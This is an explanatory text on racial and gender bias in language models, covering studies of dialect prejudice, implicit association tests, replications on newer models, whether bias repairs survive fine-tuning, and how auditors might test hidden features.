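Some of the gender associations the classifier recovered are legitimate. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful embedding should connect with women. The results for professions avoid most of this problem. Gonen and Goldberg compared each profession's original bias with the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours. The correlation fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 in the Hard-Debiased embedding and from 0.820 to 0.792 in GN-GloVe.

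### Prejudice against a dialect

Developers of language models try to reduce bias partly through human feedback. People rate the model's replies, and further training favours the kinds they rated highly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training changes how models judge speakers of African American English when nobody mentions race.

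They gave each model a tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read off the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They then did the same with a version of the tweet in Standardized American English. For each adjective,

association = average over all pairs of log[*P*(adjective after African American English) ÷ *P*(adjective after standard English)]

A positive value means the model connects the adjective more with the dialect. The researchers used 2,019 tweets with translations, plus 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. To measure open prejudice, they repeated the test with the words "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets.

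Researchers tested 12 versions of five models. When the prompt named race, GPT-4's top five adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect differed, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. For each model, they averaged people's favourability ratings of its top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

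| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 | +1.27 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 | +0.12 |

The figure of −0.22 comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal version omits the minus sign, but the published test statistic fits only the negative value.

The averages cover only nine prompts per model, so the second row is imprecise. The published standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.6 for the change. Human feedback may have softened the covert stereotypes somewhat, though clearly less than the open ones. Hofmann and colleagues found no significant difference in the strength of covert prejudice, although they also write that it is stronger in models trained with human feedback. There is better evidence that the gap between the two rows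 grew from 0.9 to 2.1, but it comes from a single pair of models.

The researchers then set up imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. They did not have the models write verdicts, but compared the probabilities of two words, such as "life" and "death", after adjusting for how likely each was without a tweet. The models favoured conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they favoured the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks are artificial.

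### Stereotyped associations and choices

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, studied models that do well when asked about bias directly. For 98% of the unanswerable questions in one standard test, GPT-4 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. One such question was which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job.

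Their first test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two group names after each. The score is

(share of one set of words paired with the stereotyped group) + (share of the other set paired with the other group) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. In one reply, GPT-4 paired five of seven sciences with "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects with "girl", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

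In the second test, the model has to make a choice. For example, GPT-4 writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then has to choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management.

The researchers ran both tests on eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19 of the 21 in each test. With tens of thousands of prompts, however, even a small bias is statistically significant. The size of the average effect on choices can be worked out from the published *t* value of 36.25 over 26,529 choices:

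(*p* − 0.5) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 26,529] = 36.25

This gives *p* ≈ 0.61, so the models made the stereotyped choice about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the association score predicts discriminatory choices in GPT-4. A one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by 2.68. They describe this as an increase in the "chance", but multiplying the odds by 2.68 does not multiply the probability by 2.68. For example, if the probability of a discriminatory choice were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

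That link is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt and its word pairings may have influenced the choice that followed. The choices also used the same themes as the word lists, which the researchers acknowledge may limit how well the result applies to realistic decisions. They caution that the evidence is mixed on whether implicit bias predicts behaviour in both people and language models.

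GPT-4's bias also depended on the form of the question. When it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it approved 97% of people from marginalised groups for favourable roles and 93% of other people. For unfavourable roles, it approved 85% of people from marginalised groups and 59% of others. The researchers conclude that separate decisions are less biased than comparisons, but the 26-point gap for unfavourable roles would still matter to the people given those roles.

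### Repeats on newer models

The dialect result has held up well. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone, and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The differences in tone and education were statistically significant in every model, and the difference in hireability was significant in 14. The hireability ratings are more worrying, because low ratings for tone might partly reflect workplace conventions about formal writing.

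Training with human feedback may even bias a model against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, the programs that score replies during this training, often give standard English higher scores. The format also affects the result, as with Bai and colleagues' choices. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares the two versions of a tweet than when it rates each one alone.

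The word association result depends more on the model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without letting the model reason first.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
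| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four still made strongly stereotyped pairings. Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude but barely reduced it for the others. The GPT row compares two separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. For Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

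Apsel and Jones then tested words that carry a positive or negative tone but have nothing to do with social groups, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change those associations in any model. This suggests that reasoning doesn't weaken associations in general, and that some models adjust their responses only on topics where their developers trained them to respond carefully. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning may make the models less biased or may only improve their scores on this test.

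### Fine-tuning a repaired model for a new task

Owners often fine-tune a language model for their own task, which could undo an earlier repair. Testing whether it does requires two controls. One is an unrepaired model that goes through all the same training, and the other is a model trained only on the final task.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used both. They studied hate-speech classifiers, which tend to flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". Their repair penalises the classifier if deleting the group's name would change its prediction. They trained a model with the repair on one set of posts, then without it on a second set. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The bias score below adds up how far each group name's false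 positive rate is from the overall rate.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second set only, no repair | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both sets, no repair | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both sets, repair during the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second set only, with repair | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Part of the early repair lasted when both datasets came from Gab. When the second dataset came from a different site, most of the improvement over the first row also appeared in the unrepaired model, so it came from the extra training. Without the unrepaired model as a control, Jin and colleagues would have credited the repair with all of the improvement. Repairing the model during the final training worked much better in every column.

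A repaired model should also be compared with one that had no earlier training. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was 10.5 points after unrepaired earlier training, 9.3 after repaired earlier training, and 8.0 with no earlier training. The repair narrowed the gap slightly but left it wider than it was without earlier training.

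*GRADIEND* (2025), which tests a repair of the same name that changes a model's weights, reports similarly mixed results. Fine-tuning on a pronoun task usually reduced measured bias even without the repair. GPT-2 was an exception, and it lost the benefit of the repair when it was fine-tuned afterwards. Applying the repair after fine-tuning prevented this loss but sometimes made the model slightly worse at the task. Some studies don't include a fine-tuned model without a repair as a baseline. For example, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) compares two repairs after fine-tuning, which can't show whether either is better than no repair.

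The data used for fine-tuning may matter more than the earlier repair. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing a model's internal bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards on two classification tasks, and that bias in the fine-tuning data explained the disparities better. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) shows that the original model's biases can still persist even when the new data do not contain them. But Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the new data can correct an inherited bias, often with little loss of performance. An owner therefore has to measure bias again after fine-tuning, whatever the original model scored.

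### Information that is present and information that is used

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier detected gender because they trained it to, but a program that sorts job applications using the same vectors might rely on gender heavily or not at all. Gonen and Goldberg argue that such a program would have ample opportunity to learn from stereotyped words. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not build such a program, and researchers studying backdoors have found that the internal features that best reveal a trigger do not always control the network's response to it.

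Removing the information completely might not be desirable either. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no associations about race could not recognise a racial stereotype.

Hofmann and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they changed the input and measured the effect on the output. When two tweets have the same meaning and the model rates their writers differently, the dialect must have made the difference. It is uncertain how much dialect would matter in a real decision, where the model would also have a work history or evidence about a crime. The researchers left such evidence out to isolate the effect of dialect. Including it might reduce that effect, or the model might interpret the same evidence less favorably when it comes from a speaker of the dialect.

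A tester could check whether a hidden feature affects a model's decisions by changing the model's internal activity. They would first find the direction in that activity that separates the two dialects, using texts with the same meaning. They would then run realistic job applications through the model, shift the activity along that direction, and see whether the recommendations changed. As a control, they would need to try shifts of the same size in random directions, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. Unchanged recommendations would be weaker evidence than changed ones, since the model might store the same information elsewhere, as the repaired embeddings did. Jin and colleagues use a simpler version of this test on the input, deleting a group's name and measuring how much the prediction changes.

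A decision audit would show whether people receive different treatment, even if nobody knows how the model produces it. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 real applications, each in African American English or standard English, writes a second version of each in the other dialect, and runs both versions through the employer's system. If the system rejects only the African American English version in 60 pairs and only the standard English version in 20, the rejection rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.7. The auditor should present applications the way the employer does, one at a time or side by side, because the format can change the amount of bias.

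The auditor could test whether the hidden information contributes to the unequal treatment by repeating the audit with the internal feature neutralised. If the gap nearly disappeared, and random shifts of the same size left it unchanged, the hidden information would be a cause. The harm to applicants would still depend on how recruiters use the recommendations, so to assess it the auditor would also need to know whom the employer interviewed and hired.
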